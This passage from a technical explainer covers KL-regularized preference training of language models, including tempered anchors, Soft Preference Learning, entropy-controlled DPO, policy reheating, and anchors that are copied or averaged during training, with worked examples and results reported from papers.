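A tempered anchor is the anchor raised to the power κ and renormalized. Setting κ to 1 leaves the anchor unchanged, and setting it to 0 makes the anchor uniform. Values below 1 flatten the anchor, and values above 1 sharpen it.

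There are two ways to lower κ, and papers often blur them. Lowering β while keeping η fixed flattens only the anchor. Raising η while keeping β fixed also weakens the reward term, and the optimum becomes

π_ref^κ · exp(κr/β) = (π_ref · exp(r/β))^κ

This is the ordinary tilted distribution, flattened as a whole. The table applies both methods to the running example with κ = 1/2.

| Reply | Ordinary optimum (η = β = 0.5) | Anchor flattened (η = 0.5, β = 0.25) | Whole policy flattened (η = 1, β = 0.5) |
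|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.657 | 0.503 | 0.480 |
| B (good) | 0.274 | 0.324 | 0.310 |
| C (good) | 0.055 | 0.145 | 0.138 |
| D (bad) | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.072 |

Flattening the anchor alone and flattening the whole policy both reduce the ratio of A's probability to C's from 12 to √12, about 3.5. Flattening the anchor alone nearly doubles the probability of the bad reply, D. Flattening the whole policy makes D almost five times as likely, because the reward then multiplies the odds of a good reply by e instead of e².

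A developer who flattens only the anchor can compensate by strengthening the reward term. With κ still at 1/2, lowering η to about 0.38 brings D back to 1.5% and leaves the ratio of A to C at 3.5. This works because the reward in the example is exactly right. A learned reward contains errors, and a smaller η amplifies them.

### Why bad replies can swamp good ones

The running example has only one bad reply, but nearly all possible token sequences are incoherent. Each incoherent sequence has a tiny probability under the anchor, and flattening increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor.

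Suppose n replies share a total probability of m equally. After each probability is raised to the power κ, and before renormalizing, their combined weight is

n · (m/n)^κ = m^κ · n^(1−κ)

At κ = 1, a group of replies has a weight that depends only on its total probability, but below 1 the weight also depends on how many replies are in the group. For example, suppose 100 good replies equally share 99% of the anchor's probability and a million incoherent replies equally share the other 1%. At κ = 1/2, the good group's weight is about 10 and the incoherent group's is 100, so the flattened anchor produces an incoherent reply 91% of the time.

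The reward only partly corrects this. If good replies score 1 point higher than incoherent ones and η is 0.5, the optimal policy gives an incoherent reply 0.14% of the time with the original anchor and 58% of the time with the flattened one. With a milder exponent of 0.9, the rate rises to only 0.54%. The safe range for κ therefore depends on how many bad replies there are and how well the reward separates them from good ones.

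Flattening also shifts probability toward longer replies. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a particular 100-token reply is 1,024 times as likely as a particular 110-token reply. Flattening with κ = 1/2 reduces that ratio to 32.

### Tempering whole replies or single tokens

The exponent κ applies to the probability of a whole reply, whereas a sampling temperature of T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes at every step. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two are not equivalent and describes the belief that they are as a common misconception.

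Suppose a model answers a question with only "yes" 35% of the time. Otherwise it says "no" and adds one of two explanations, the first 60% of the time and the second 40%.

| Reply | Original probability | Whole replies tempered, κ = 1/2 | Token temperature, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.350 | 0.343 | 0.423 |
| No, first explanation | 0.390 | 0.362 | 0.318 |
| No, second explanation | 0.260 | 0.295 | 0.259 |

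Tempering whole replies keeps them in their original order. Token temperature makes "yes" the most likely reply, because "no" loses probability at the first step and its explanations are then flattened separately. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact formula for the difference. For two possible next tokens a and b,

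odds with whole replies tempered = odds with token temperature × exp((1 − κ)(H_κ(a) − H_κ(b)))

where H_κ(a) is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible continuations after a are. They state the result for sharpening, but the same algebra holds for flattening. When κ is above 1, tempering whole replies favors tokens with a few likely continuations, compared with token temperature. When κ is below 1, it favors tokens with many possible continuations. In the example, it multiplies the odds of "no" by 1.41. At the last token there are no continuations left, and the two methods agree, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) also shows for sharpening.

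Raising the token temperature can also make text incoherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) explains that lowering the temperature takes probability away from the many unlikely tokens, which reduces diversity. Raising it gives them more. Suppose that at each step one token dominates and 50,000 junk tokens share a total probability of 1 in 100,000. That total rises to about 1 in 2,400 at T = 1.2 and about 1 in 60 at T = 1.5. The chance of at least one junk token in a 500-token reply is 0.5% at T = 1, 19% at T = 1.2 and nearly 100% at T = 1.5.

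*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) attributes failures in long texts to the accumulation of such small errors. It tested several rules that discard unlikely tokens before sampling. One of them, min-p, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the median number of tokens min-p kept went from 1 to 14, while top-p, another common rule, ended up keeping most of the vocabulary.

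A tempered anchor is easy to use as a penalty target but hard to sample from. The DPO loss uses only the anchor's log-probabilities for two given replies. The developer multiplies these by κ, and the normalizing constant cancels. Drawing replies from the tempered distribution requires comparing whole sequences, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing samplers are inaccurate with realistic compute. Developers can avoid this difficulty by tempering each next-token distribution instead, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their GPT-2 anchor.

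### Soft Preference Learning

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) introduces Soft Preference Learning (SPL), a method with separate weights. Despite the paper's title, SPL is unrelated to Nath and colleagues' DPL method. SPL is motivated by social choice theory, which studies how to combine a group's preferences. If a share p of people prefer one of two replies, that reply's probability under the ordinary optimum is proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). A small β therefore exaggerates majorities, as Xiao and colleagues also found. If the anchor gives both replies equal probability, β = 0.1 and opinion is split 80 to 20, the policy gives the majority's reply 99.9999% of the time.

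The exponent 1/β is large because the KL penalty is weak, although Slocum and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to the penalty. Raising β to 1 would remove the exaggeration, but the policy would keep the anchor's full bias. If the anchor favored the minority's reply by 9 to 1, the policy would choose the majority's reply only 31% of the time. Setting η = 1 and β = 0.1 would raise this to 76%. Separate weights therefore let a policy represent people's preferences while keeping a weak pull towards the anchor.

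They also argue that a model given ordinary training would nearly always choose the same one of two synonyms, even if people had no strong preference between them. If the anchor gives both words equal probability, this is true at β = 0.01, where a 55 to 45 preference becomes about 500 million to one, but at β = 0.1 the same preference becomes only 88 to 12.

The SPL loss differs from the DPO loss only in the weight on the policy's term:

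Loss = −log σ( η log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Lowering β in this loss would flatten only the anchor. In their experiments, Slocum and colleagues kept β at 0.1 and raised η, which flattens the whole policy. They call η/β the global temperature, so κ is the inverse of that temperature.

They first fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, at global temperatures from 1 to 11. For comparison, they trained a model with ordinary DPO and sampled from it at token temperatures up to 1.5. They plotted three measures of quality against three measures of diversity, calculating diversity from 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with token temperature in all nine comparisons. It was better than DPO with min-p, top-p and a similar rule called top-k in six of the nine.

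At a token temperature of 1.4, DPO's stories contained strings of non-words. SPL's text also got worse as the global temperature rose, but it never became mostly nonsensical, even at a temperature of 11. A plausible explanation is that SPL, like the losses that have no anchor, trains on fixed pairs of fluent replies. Slocum and colleagues point out that tempering whole replies keeps the best ones most likely, but this does not explain the result, because a million unlikely replies can still have more total probability than a hundred likely ones.

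Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best with η between β and 1. Setting η to 1 would represent preferences proportionally. Raters disagreed on 37% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, and much of this disagreement may be noise that a fully proportional policy would reproduce.

### Repeated attempts at math problems

Flattening could help when a model can try a problem many times and a checker picks out a correct answer. Slocum and colleagues tested this with a Mistral 7B SFT model they trained on UltraFeedback. They drew 128 samples per problem on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The table shows pass@128 in percent.

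| Problems | DPO | DPO, T = 1.1 | DPO, T = 1.2 | SPL, η/β = 1.1 | SPL, η/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8 | 98.5 | 92.9 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 21.7 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, easy | 92.8 | 94.5 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 86.1 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 21.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

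On hard GSM8K problems, SPL at a global temperature of 1.1 beat ordinary DPO by almost 10 percentage points and the best token temperature by about 4, but at 1.2 it did worse than ordinary DPO. On hard MATH problems, 1.2 was the best setting, though the gain over DPO was smaller. Ordinary DPO was best on medium problems and usually on easy ones, and its lead was clearest when the model had only a few attempts. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p to both methods, DPO was better on hard GSM8K problems and SPL was better on hard MATH problems. SPL therefore does not consistently beat simpler sampling methods.

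The pattern follows from the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N if each attempt succeeds with probability p. With 128 attempts, raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% on a hard problem increases this chance from 12% to 23%. Lowering p from 10% to 5% on an easier problem reduces the chance only from nearly 100% to 99.9%. SPL's average accuracy per sample on hard GSM8K problems was lower than DPO's (1.24% versus 1.43%), but its advantage came from spreading its successes over more problems. Between 30% and 40% of DPO's 128 solutions repeated earlier ones, and SPL produced 17% more unique solutions on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

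### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers to which it assigns 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Slocum and colleagues measured calibration on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the answers A, B, C and D. Ordinary DPO made the model less well calibrated than the SFT model. Raising the global temperature soon made calibration better than the SFT model's, while accuracy stayed about the same. At global temperatures slightly above 1, SPL was both more accurate and better calibrated than DPO.

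These results are weaker evidence for SPL in particular, because each answer was a single letter, and tempering a single-token reply is the same as applying a token temperature. At the exact optimum, SPL would therefore give the same probabilities as a DPO model sampled at a higher temperature, and raising the temperature requires no extra training.

### When sharpening helps

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2024) uses the same loss, but mainly to sharpen the policy. Its method, H-DPO, multiplies the entropy weight by a factor α, so η = αβ and κ = 1/α. An α below 1 sharpens the anchor and strengthens the effect of the reward.

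Some researchers argue that the reverse KL can spread a policy too widely. When they fitted a single bell curve to a two-peaked distribution by minimizing the reverse KL, the curve covered both peaks and the valley between them. With α = 0.6, it settled on one peak. The problem arises because one bell curve cannot represent two peaks. A language model is far more flexible, so the example is only suggestive.

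Omura and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B SFT model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds per setting. The table gives average scores in percent and the average entropy of the replies at a sampling temperature of 1. HumanEval tests coding, and IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

| α | κ | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
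| 0.95 | 1.05 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

Mild sharpening improved all three scores. The GSM8K gain is uncertain because the reported spread across seeds was about two points, but the best HumanEval gain was much larger than that benchmark's spread of about half a point. At α = 0.8, the HumanEval score fell below DPO's.

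With many samples per problem, sharpening still did better on GSM8K, but flattening with α = 1.1 did better on HumanEval beyond 100 samples. The GSM8K result doesn't necessarily contradict SPL's gains, because those were limited to hard problems, while Omura and colleagues reported results for the whole test. Of the several sampling temperatures they tried, 0.5 usually worked best for ordinary DPO on GSM8K, which suggests that its distribution was too flat for that task.

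Training a sharper policy also doesn't have to mean less varied answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the models with smaller α lost less accuracy as the sampling temperature rose. At the same accuracy, their samples had higher entropy than DPO's. So a policy's entropy at temperature 1 is a poor guide to how varied its answers can be at acceptable quality.

Sharpening a base model can improve its reasoning without a reward. Karan and Du sampled approximately from a base model's distribution raised to a power above 1. They repeatedly rewrote parts of a reply and accepted or rejected each change according to the likelihoods. The method nearly matched RL with GRPO on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and beat it on HumanEval. It also solved more problems than the RL-trained model when both had many attempts at each problem.

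Tomihari and Sato show that this sharpened distribution, with exponent 1 + 1/β, is also the optimum of KL-regularized RL when the reward is the anchor's own log-probability. Typicality bias in raters has the same form, so it unintentionally sharpens the anchor. Tomihari and Sato also show that sharpening improves the true reward only when likelier replies tend to be better. Flattening improves it only when likelier replies tend to be worse. Where the anchor's most likely replies are usually correct, flattening therefore makes the average reply worse, although it may still help on problems where the likely replies are wrong.

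### How much to trust the anchor

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, adjust κ and the reward weight independently, so their method can flatten the anchor alone. It changes how replies are chosen and leaves the model's weights as they are. The procedure draws n replies from the anchor and gives each a score:

score(y) = (κ − 1) · log π_ref(y) + r(y)/η

The method then picks one of the n replies with probability proportional to exp(score). The first term of the score uses κ − 1 because sampling the replies from the anchor already contributes one power of π_ref. The KL divergence between the target distribution and the method's output distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

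The sample size limits how much flattening can achieve. In the running example, C appears among eight samples only 34% of the time. Otherwise, no value of κ can make the method choose it. Using a flattened anchor as a training target avoids this limit in theory, although the policy still has to sample the reply during RL.

Wang and colleagues tested how the best κ depends on the reward's accuracy. The anchor was LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images and text, and the questions came from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science dataset. They used an artificial reward that favored the correct answer at a rate they controlled. Because each answer was one letter, they could compute the target distribution exactly. They tuned both weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others.

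Without the reward, the model scored 63.4% with sampled answers and 66.1% when its most likely answer was always used. When the reward was very accurate, the best κ was close to zero, which almost removes the anchor. The best κ was larger when the reward was moderately accurate. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing on this test, the best reward weight was negative. Two other models gave similar results.

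The best κ in this experiment reflects how much useful information the anchor adds to the reward. The experiment does not show which κ is best for diversity, because each question had one correct answer and the researchers were maximizing accuracy. The main danger of flattening is that it moves probability onto a large set of incoherent replies, which could not happen here because each question had only two to five possible answers. In open-ended text, a κ near zero would be much riskier, even with an accurate reward.

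Wang and colleagues also extend the formula to pools of several models. For one anchor and one reward, their main practical lesson is that practitioners can choose both weights using a small set of problems with reliable answers. The experiments used small models on a single desktop graphics card, so the best values may not carry over to larger systems.

### Training a higher temperature into the policy

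A policy that has already become too narrow can be flattened directly, which Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) call policy reheating in *Internalize the Temperature*. They tested it on RLVR for math using the DAPO recipe with no KL penalty, so the method involves no anchor.

They ran RL until the policy's average token entropy fell below 0.08 nats and stayed low. They then paused RL and made a flatter version of the policy by dividing its logits by 1.2. For up to 15 steps, they trained the policy to match this version on its own samples, recomputing the flatter version from the current policy at each step. Once entropy rose above 0.12 nats, they resumed RL. This added 15% to 17% to the RL training time.

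Yang and colleagues compared reheating with ordinary RL and with a simpler method that raised the sampling temperature to 1.2 for the rest of training. The scores are single-sample accuracy and pass@8, in percent, averaged over five math tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, one sample | Qwen3-4B, pass@8 | Qwen3-8B, one sample | Qwen3-8B, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 29.4 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.6 |
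| Higher sampling temperature | 30.9 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 52.7 |
| Reheating | 31.5 | 46.1 | 36.6 | 54.7 |

Reheating was best on all four averages, but its lead over the simpler method was small. Three of the five tests were annual AIME competitions with 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises pass@8 on that test by 3.3 points.

The direction of the KL between the policy and the flatter version also mattered. The results above used the forward KL, which trains the policy to match the flatter probabilities. Yang and colleagues show that the reverse KL is locally equivalent to maximizing entropy. With the reverse KL, the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 was 50.1%, below that of ordinary RL. They suggest that the forward KL works better because it keeps the policy's existing ranking of alternatives.

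Reheating is safe only for a policy that is already very narrow. When Yang and colleagues applied it to the 8-billion-parameter base model before any RL, entropy rose from about 0.8 nats to over 7 nats within 17 steps. Entropy also rose rapidly when they reheated a collapsed policy for too long. The flatter target is repeatedly recomputed from the current policy, which helps explain these increases because the flattening compounds. If the policy fully matched the target each time, ten rounds would raise its original token probabilities to the power (1/1.2)^10, or about 0.16.

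Flattening an SFT model to use as an anchor would move more probability to junk tokens than flattening a collapsed RL policy at the same temperature, because SFT models usually have much higher entropy. Keeping a single flattened anchor fixed avoids the runaway feedback, but the developer still needs to check how often its samples are coherent before relying on it.

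## What happens if the anchor moves during training?

If developers replace or update the anchor as the policy learns, the policy can drift further from the original model than it would with a fixed anchor at the same β, because the KL penalty measures drift from a more recent model. Win rates were higher with a moving anchor in several experiments. But if the anchor moves too fast or too far, its quality declines and the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to a good model.

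### Each round loosens the constraint

Suppose training reaches the exact optimum. The developer then copies the policy into the anchor and trains again with the same reward and the same β. If π₀ is the original anchor, the first two rounds give

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

and after k rounds

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β)

If each of k rounds uses the previous round's optimum as its anchor, with the same reward and KL weight β, the final optimum is the same as that of a single run with the original anchor and a KL weight of β/k. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.5 have the same optimum as one run at β = 0.05. With enough rounds, nearly all the probability goes to the replies with the highest reward.

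In the running example, the probability of the bad reply, D, falls to 1.5% after one round, 0.2% after two and 0.03% after three. The good replies A and C have equal rewards, so A stays 12 times as likely as C after every round.

The effect of a reward gap compounds over rounds. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.5, each round multiplies the probability ratio of two replies by e^0.2, or about 1.22, and ten rounds multiply it by e², or about 7.4. If A had the higher reward, the ratio of A to C would grow from 12:1 to about 89:1 after ten rounds. If C had the higher reward, the ratio would shrink to about 1.6:1, and C would become more likely than A in the thirteenth round.

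Real training stops short of the optimum, which slows this compounding but creates another problem. Suppose the feedback loop that favors common replies has pushed the ratio of A to C from 12:1 to 34:1. A fixed anchor still pulls the ratio back toward 12:1. Once the developer replaces the anchor with a copy of the current policy, the penalty discourages moving away from 34:1. A moving anchor can therefore lock in an accidental loss of diversity.

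### How developers update the anchor

**Hard copies.** The simplest rule copies the policy's weights into the anchor every τ training steps. Between copies, training proceeds as it would with a fixed anchor. Each copy resets the measured KL to zero.

**Soft averaging.** Another rule moves the anchor part of the way towards the policy at each update:

new anchor weights = s · policy weights + (1 − s) · old anchor weights

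The share s sets how fast the anchor moves toward the current policy. At s = 1, each update replaces the anchor with a copy of the current policy, and at s = 0 the anchor stays fixed. Repeated updates make the anchor an exponential moving average (EMA) of past policies.

Averaging two models' weights can give different probabilities from averaging their outputs. For example, a model with two weights, u and v, that answers "yes" with probability σ(u·v) will do so 98% of the time whether both weights are 2 or both are −2. Averaging those two sets of weights gives zeros, and the resulting model answers "yes" only 50% of the time. Soft updates usually avoid such failures because the policy and the anchor start from the same weights and stay fairly close together.

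Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, analyze how far an averaged anchor trails the policy. In a simplified version of their model, the reward pushes the policy a distance v at each step, and the penalty pulls it back by c times its distance from the anchor, which they call the lag. The policy therefore moves v − c·lag, while the anchor moves s·lag. The lag stops changing when these are equal:

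lag = v / (s + c)

With a fixed anchor, s is zero, and the policy stops once the lag reaches v/c. An averaged anchor only slows the policy, and both models keep moving at a speed of v·s/(s + c). If s and c are both 0.01, that is half the speed of a policy with no penalty.

sDPO splits the preference data into parts and runs DPO on each in turn, using the policy from one stage as the anchor for the next. If the parts imply rewards r₁, …, r_k, the exact optimum after k stages is proportional to π₀ · exp((r₁ + … + r_k)/β), where π₀ is the initial anchor. Iterative DPO works the same way but generates new replies and preference pairs before each round.

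Methods described as "resets" can move either the anchor or the policy. ProRL, a 2025 recipe from NVIDIA for long RL runs on reasoning problems, periodically copies a recent policy into the anchor and restarts the optimizer. This prevents the KL term from dominating the loss late in training. Elastic Reset, from 2023, moves the policy back to a running average of its own weights, then resets that average to the initial model. Zhang and Ba point out that Elastic Reset does not use the average as its anchor.

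### Copying and averaging in DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests hard and soft updates in DPO and calls the method TR-DPO. "TR" stands for trust region, a zone around the current solution that limits each optimization step.

Gorbatovski and colleagues begin their explanation with the weight DPO gives each pair, σ(β(Δref − Δθ)). This weight shrinks as the policy's margin increasingly exceeds the anchor's, so the loss becomes flat. DPO often lowers the probabilities of both replies, which shifts probability to replies outside the training data, and they suggest that a flat loss makes this hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the anchor makes the margins equal again, which returns every weight to 0.5.

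The first test of TR-DPO used a toy problem with nine possible sequences and one preference pair. Averaged over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the pair, while both versions of TR-DPO moved it to the chosen sequence.

They then trained models from the open Pythia family on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared 500 replies from each TR-DPO model with replies from ordinary DPO. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that TR-DPO won and lost, with β = 0.05, hard copies every 512 steps and soft updates with s = 0.6.

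| Model size | Update | Dialogue, wins–losses | Summaries, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | Soft | 42.4–32.4 | 46.4–41.8 |
| 2.8 billion | Hard | 39.8–36.8 | 47.4–42.0 |
| 6.9 billion | Soft | 35.0–40.6 | 40.0–47.8 |
| 6.9 billion | Hard | 39.6–37.4 | 49.4–41.0 |
| 12 billion | Soft | 40.0–36.0 | 43.8–45.0 |
| 12 billion | Hard | 39.4–34.2 | 42.0–45.6 |

Hard copies were ahead in five of six comparisons and soft updates in three. Sampling error on the gap between wins and losses is about four points, so most of these leads are uncertain. The summary results are also weak evidence for moving the anchor. That dataset provides only about 573 training steps, so the single copy came 61 steps before the end, when the learning rate had decayed most of the way. A change that late is unlikely to have had a large effect.

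Moving the anchor quickly made results much worse. With soft updates at s = 0.8, the smallest model won 19.0% of the summary comparisons and lost 75.4%. With hard copies every 64 steps, it won 30.4% and lost 59.6%.

The result was much clearer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for hard copies. The numbers of copies follow from the dataset size and batch size.

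| Steps between copies | Copies during training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | 0 | 18.2 |
| 256 | 1 | 20.3 |
| 128 | 3 | 21.7 |
| 64 | 7 | 24.3 |
| 32 | 14 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 29 | 26.4 |

The win rate rose steadily up to 14 copies. Copying more often than every 16 steps made training and generation unstable. With a copy at every step, every pair would always have a weight of 0.5, and the loss would keep pushing the two replies apart no matter how well the policy had learned the pair.

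Soft updates did almost as well, reaching 27.3 at s = 0.8. The gain over DPO was smaller when training started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3, which already scored 24.9. DPO reached 40.3, compared with 43.5 for soft updates and 42.8 for hard copies. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper instead of rerunning DPO, so other differences in training could account for some of the gain.

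The soft-update results are also hard to reconcile with the stated schedule. An anchor that moved 80% of the way to the policy's weights at every step would trail the policy by little more than one step, following it much more closely than the hard-copied anchor that made training unstable. Perhaps the soft updates ran less often than the paper states.

### Is a moving anchor just a smaller β?

At the exact optimum, moving the anchor is equivalent to lowering β, so three exact rounds at β = 0.03 have the same optimum as one run at β = 0.01. One of Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparisons on the dialogue data fits this prediction surprisingly well. Their TR-DPO run at β = 0.03 had three phases, because it copied the policy into the anchor at steps 512 and 1,024, and it drifted as far from the SFT model as ordinary DPO at β = 0.01. The match may be partly luck, because the last phase lasted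 only about 230 steps and soft updates reached the same distance.

But the two policies differed in quality. GPT-4 rated their replies to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. TR-DPO and DPO had similar ratings at low KL, but at higher KL DPO's ratings fell while TR-DPO's held up better. TR-DPO also gave higher probabilities than DPO did to both the chosen and the rejected replies in the training data, which suggests that less probability had shifted to other text.

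As with Pre-DPO, the advantage seems to come from the training path. It is less clear that the flat loss explains the advantage. Gorbatovski and colleagues say that a smaller β also keeps the loss from flattening, yet DPO with a smaller β did worse. Updating the anchor also helped KTO, a related method trained on individual good and bad replies, even though KTO did not leak probability in the toy problem.

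### Averaged anchors in reinforcement learning

WARP, an RLHF method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, penalizes drift from an anchor whose weights are a running average of the policy's own. It trains several policies this way and merges their weights. Before the next round, it moves the merged model part of the way back towards the initial model, which limits how far the policy can drift over successive rounds.

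Zhang and Ba applied an averaged anchor to RL with verifiable rewards and changed how training calculates the KL penalty. WARP penalizes the KL of the whole reply, so each token's penalty also includes any drift that follows it. Zhang and Ba penalize drift separately at each token, as GRPO does. Their top-k method calculates the KL exactly for the k most likely next tokens and estimates the rest from a sample. The formula for repeated rounds assumes a penalty on whole replies, so it describes this method only loosely.

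They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to answer questions using a search engine. The table gives average accuracy over seven datasets.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.9% |
| WARP | 10.6% |
| GRPO with a fixed anchor | 31.2% |
| GRPO with an averaged anchor | 34.8% |
| Averaged anchor and top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Averaged anchor and top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

The averaged anchor added 3.6 points. Switching to the top-k forward KL added another 7.5, so most of the gain came from changing the penalty. Zhang and Ba blame WARP's poor score on its whole-reply penalty, but comparing two complete methods can't show whether the penalty was the cause. With the top-k penalty, an anchor that moved 1% of the way to the policy every ten steps did better than a fixed one.

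They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned for reasoning. Their method averaged 52.8% accuracy on six sets of math problems, compared with 50.3% for GRPO, and reached 53.9% on OlympiadBench, compared with 50.8%. The paper attributes these gains to the averaged anchor in its discussion, but to the anchor and the top-k penalty together in its abstract.

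Zhang and Ba also show that for the lag to remain stable, the product of the learning rate, β and the steepest curvature of the KL must be less than 2 − s. With a slow average such as s = 0.01, the limit is 1.99, almost the same as the limit of 2 for a fixed anchor. A stable lag keeps the anchor and the policy close to each other, but both could still drift together towards bad text.

### Smaller differences and mixed results

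*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) found little difference between a fixed SFT anchor and an averaged one that moved 0.5% of the way to the policy at each update. The paper compared them on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a version of DPO that gives less weight to unreliable preference pairs and rewards well-structured reasoning.

| Task | Anchor | Score | Calibration error |
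|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Fixed | 62.4 | 0.094 |
| GSM8K | Averaged | 62.8 | 0.087 |
| Open-domain questions | Fixed | 44.7 | 0.102 |
| Open-domain questions | Averaged | 45.1 | 0.096 |

The paper labels these scores win rates in this comparison, but its main results list the same score, 62.8, as the percentage of exactly correct answers. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, a gain of 0.4 points is about five problems, well within sampling error. Calibration error fell slightly on both tasks.

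In *ADPO*, Wang (2025) found larger differences but did not use a language model. The policy was a network with about 50,000 parameters, trained on noisy preferences to choose among four candidates. Training ran for 80 passes through the data. One anchor stayed fixed, and the other copied the policy every five passes. The score is the probability the policy gives to the best candidate, so random guessing would score 0.25.

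| Problem with the data | Fixed anchor | Moving anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise with outliers | 0.702 | 0.780 |
| Different training and test conditions | 0.706 | 0.698 |
| Deliberately reversed labels | 0.740 | 0.785 |
| Noise with extreme values | 0.709 | 0.759 |

The moving anchor did better in three of the four settings. But Wang calculated the score from the ratio of the policy to the anchor, not from the policy's own probabilities. Copying the policy into the anchor resets this ratio, so the moving-anchor score reflects only what the policy learned after the latest copy. It does not show how often the policy itself would choose the best candidate.

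Wang also trained small networks to imitate controllers for two simulated robots. The fixed anchor gave a higher average reward on one robot (279 versus 167), and the averaged anchor gave a higher average reward on the other (856 versus 177). Each setting had only five runs, and rewards varied widely between runs, so these results do not show that either kind of anchor is better in general. Wang's analysis guarantees steady improvement only between anchor updates, because each update changes the loss that training minimizes.

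### When the anchor itself gets worse

The KL penalty helps only if the anchor produces good text. Suppose that in the running example, the original anchor gives a garbled reply a probability of one in a million, but a faulty reward model gives it a reward of 2, compared with 1 for the good replies. At β = 0.5, each exact round multiplies the garbled reply's odds relative to the good replies by e².

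| Round | Probability of the garbled reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 15% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 8 | 91% |

In a single run, the original anchor makes the error almost harmless. By the seventh round, the anchor gives the garbled reply 15% of the time, so it does little to suppress it. The KL is then only 0.46 nats from the current anchor but about 7.3 nats from the original. Developers who use a moving anchor should therefore also track drift from the original model.

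Fu and Xue (2026, *TPMM-DPO*) studied how noisy labels affect iterative DPO. They ran three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using each round's policy as the next anchor. A reward model labeled new pairs before the later rounds, and Fu and Xue reversed a random share of the labels. GPT-4.1-nano then compared the policy's replies with the SFT model's. The table gives win rates in percent.

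| Reversed labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The formula for exact rounds explains only part of this pattern. When 70% of the labels are reversed, the data favor worse replies, and each round should move the policy further toward them. But when 10% or 30% are reversed, the labels still favor better replies on average, so win rates should keep rising, only more slowly. The decline in round 3 suggests that the policy also learned errors specific to the sampled pairs, and that these errors carried over to later rounds through the anchor.

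As a remedy, Fu and Xue use a weighted average of the parameters of all earlier policies as the anchor. They learn the averaging weights from preference data and add a term that discourages relying on a single model. With 10% of labels reversed, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%, while a simple average reached 63.7%. sDPO's win rate against the same fixed SFT baseline is 61.8%.

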